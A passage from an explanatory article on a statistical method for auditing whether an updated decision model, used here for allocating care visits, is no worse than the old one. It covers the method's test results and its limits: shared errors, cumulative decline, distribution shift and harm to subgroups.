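Balachandran's full method uses wider margins than this example so that the office can look at the results every day and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Doing that with an ordinary margin of error would produce too many false approvals. The tests covered 785 pairs of old and new models, including small language models. With a tolerance of one point, 56 per cent of the audits of acceptable updates needed no cases checked. Where the versions disagreed more often, the typical audit needed 327 cases checked, compared with 2,906 when the checks were spread over all cases. Balachandran ran the test more than once on each pair. The method raised no alarms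 in the 2,406 main test runs where the update did no harm, and it raised one in 651 of the 660 runs where the update made a model at least two points worse.

### What "no worse" leaves out

Comparing the versions can't reveal errors in the 9,700 files on which they agree. If the old score was wrong about 2,000 of those people, the new score is wrong about them too.

Small losses can also add up, because each correct approval permits a loss of up to the tolerance. If every Sunday's refit may be one point worse than the last, 52 correct approvals could in theory leave the score 52 points worse after a year. Balachandran shows how to keep the risk of any false approval low across an unlimited series of updates, and says that this rules out a gradual decline in quality, but it does not prevent a decline that happens through correct approvals. The office could prevent this by also comparing each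 new version with the one the auditor first examined, a practical form of the periodic check that CERRE suggests.

That requires the office to keep the original version usable. An office that rents its model can't do so once the provider retires it, as Google and Mistral did with models used in Facchini's study. The method also works only for decisions that a nurse or another assessor can mark as right or wrong. It could compare two language models' yes-or-no recommendations about visits, but its guarantees don't cover the quality of the reasons the models write.

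The result is an average over the cases that arrived during the test. When Balachandran made the mix of cases change in sudden bursts, the method's range missed the true value in about 16 per cent of runs, when it should have missed in no more than 5 per cent. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 6.5 per cent of the restarted periods. An average can also hide harm to one group. The office could ask for a separate verdict for each district, but this would require more assessments and would cover only groups that somebody has thought to name.

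Mrs Lind may be one of the 140 people about whom the old version was right and the new one wrong. The certificate would then be correct even though she lost a visit because of the update, and it would not include the reason she was refused. But the comparison also gives the office a list of everyone whose decision the update would change. Those who would lose a visit have good reason to ask why, and a nurse could look at their files before the new version takes over.
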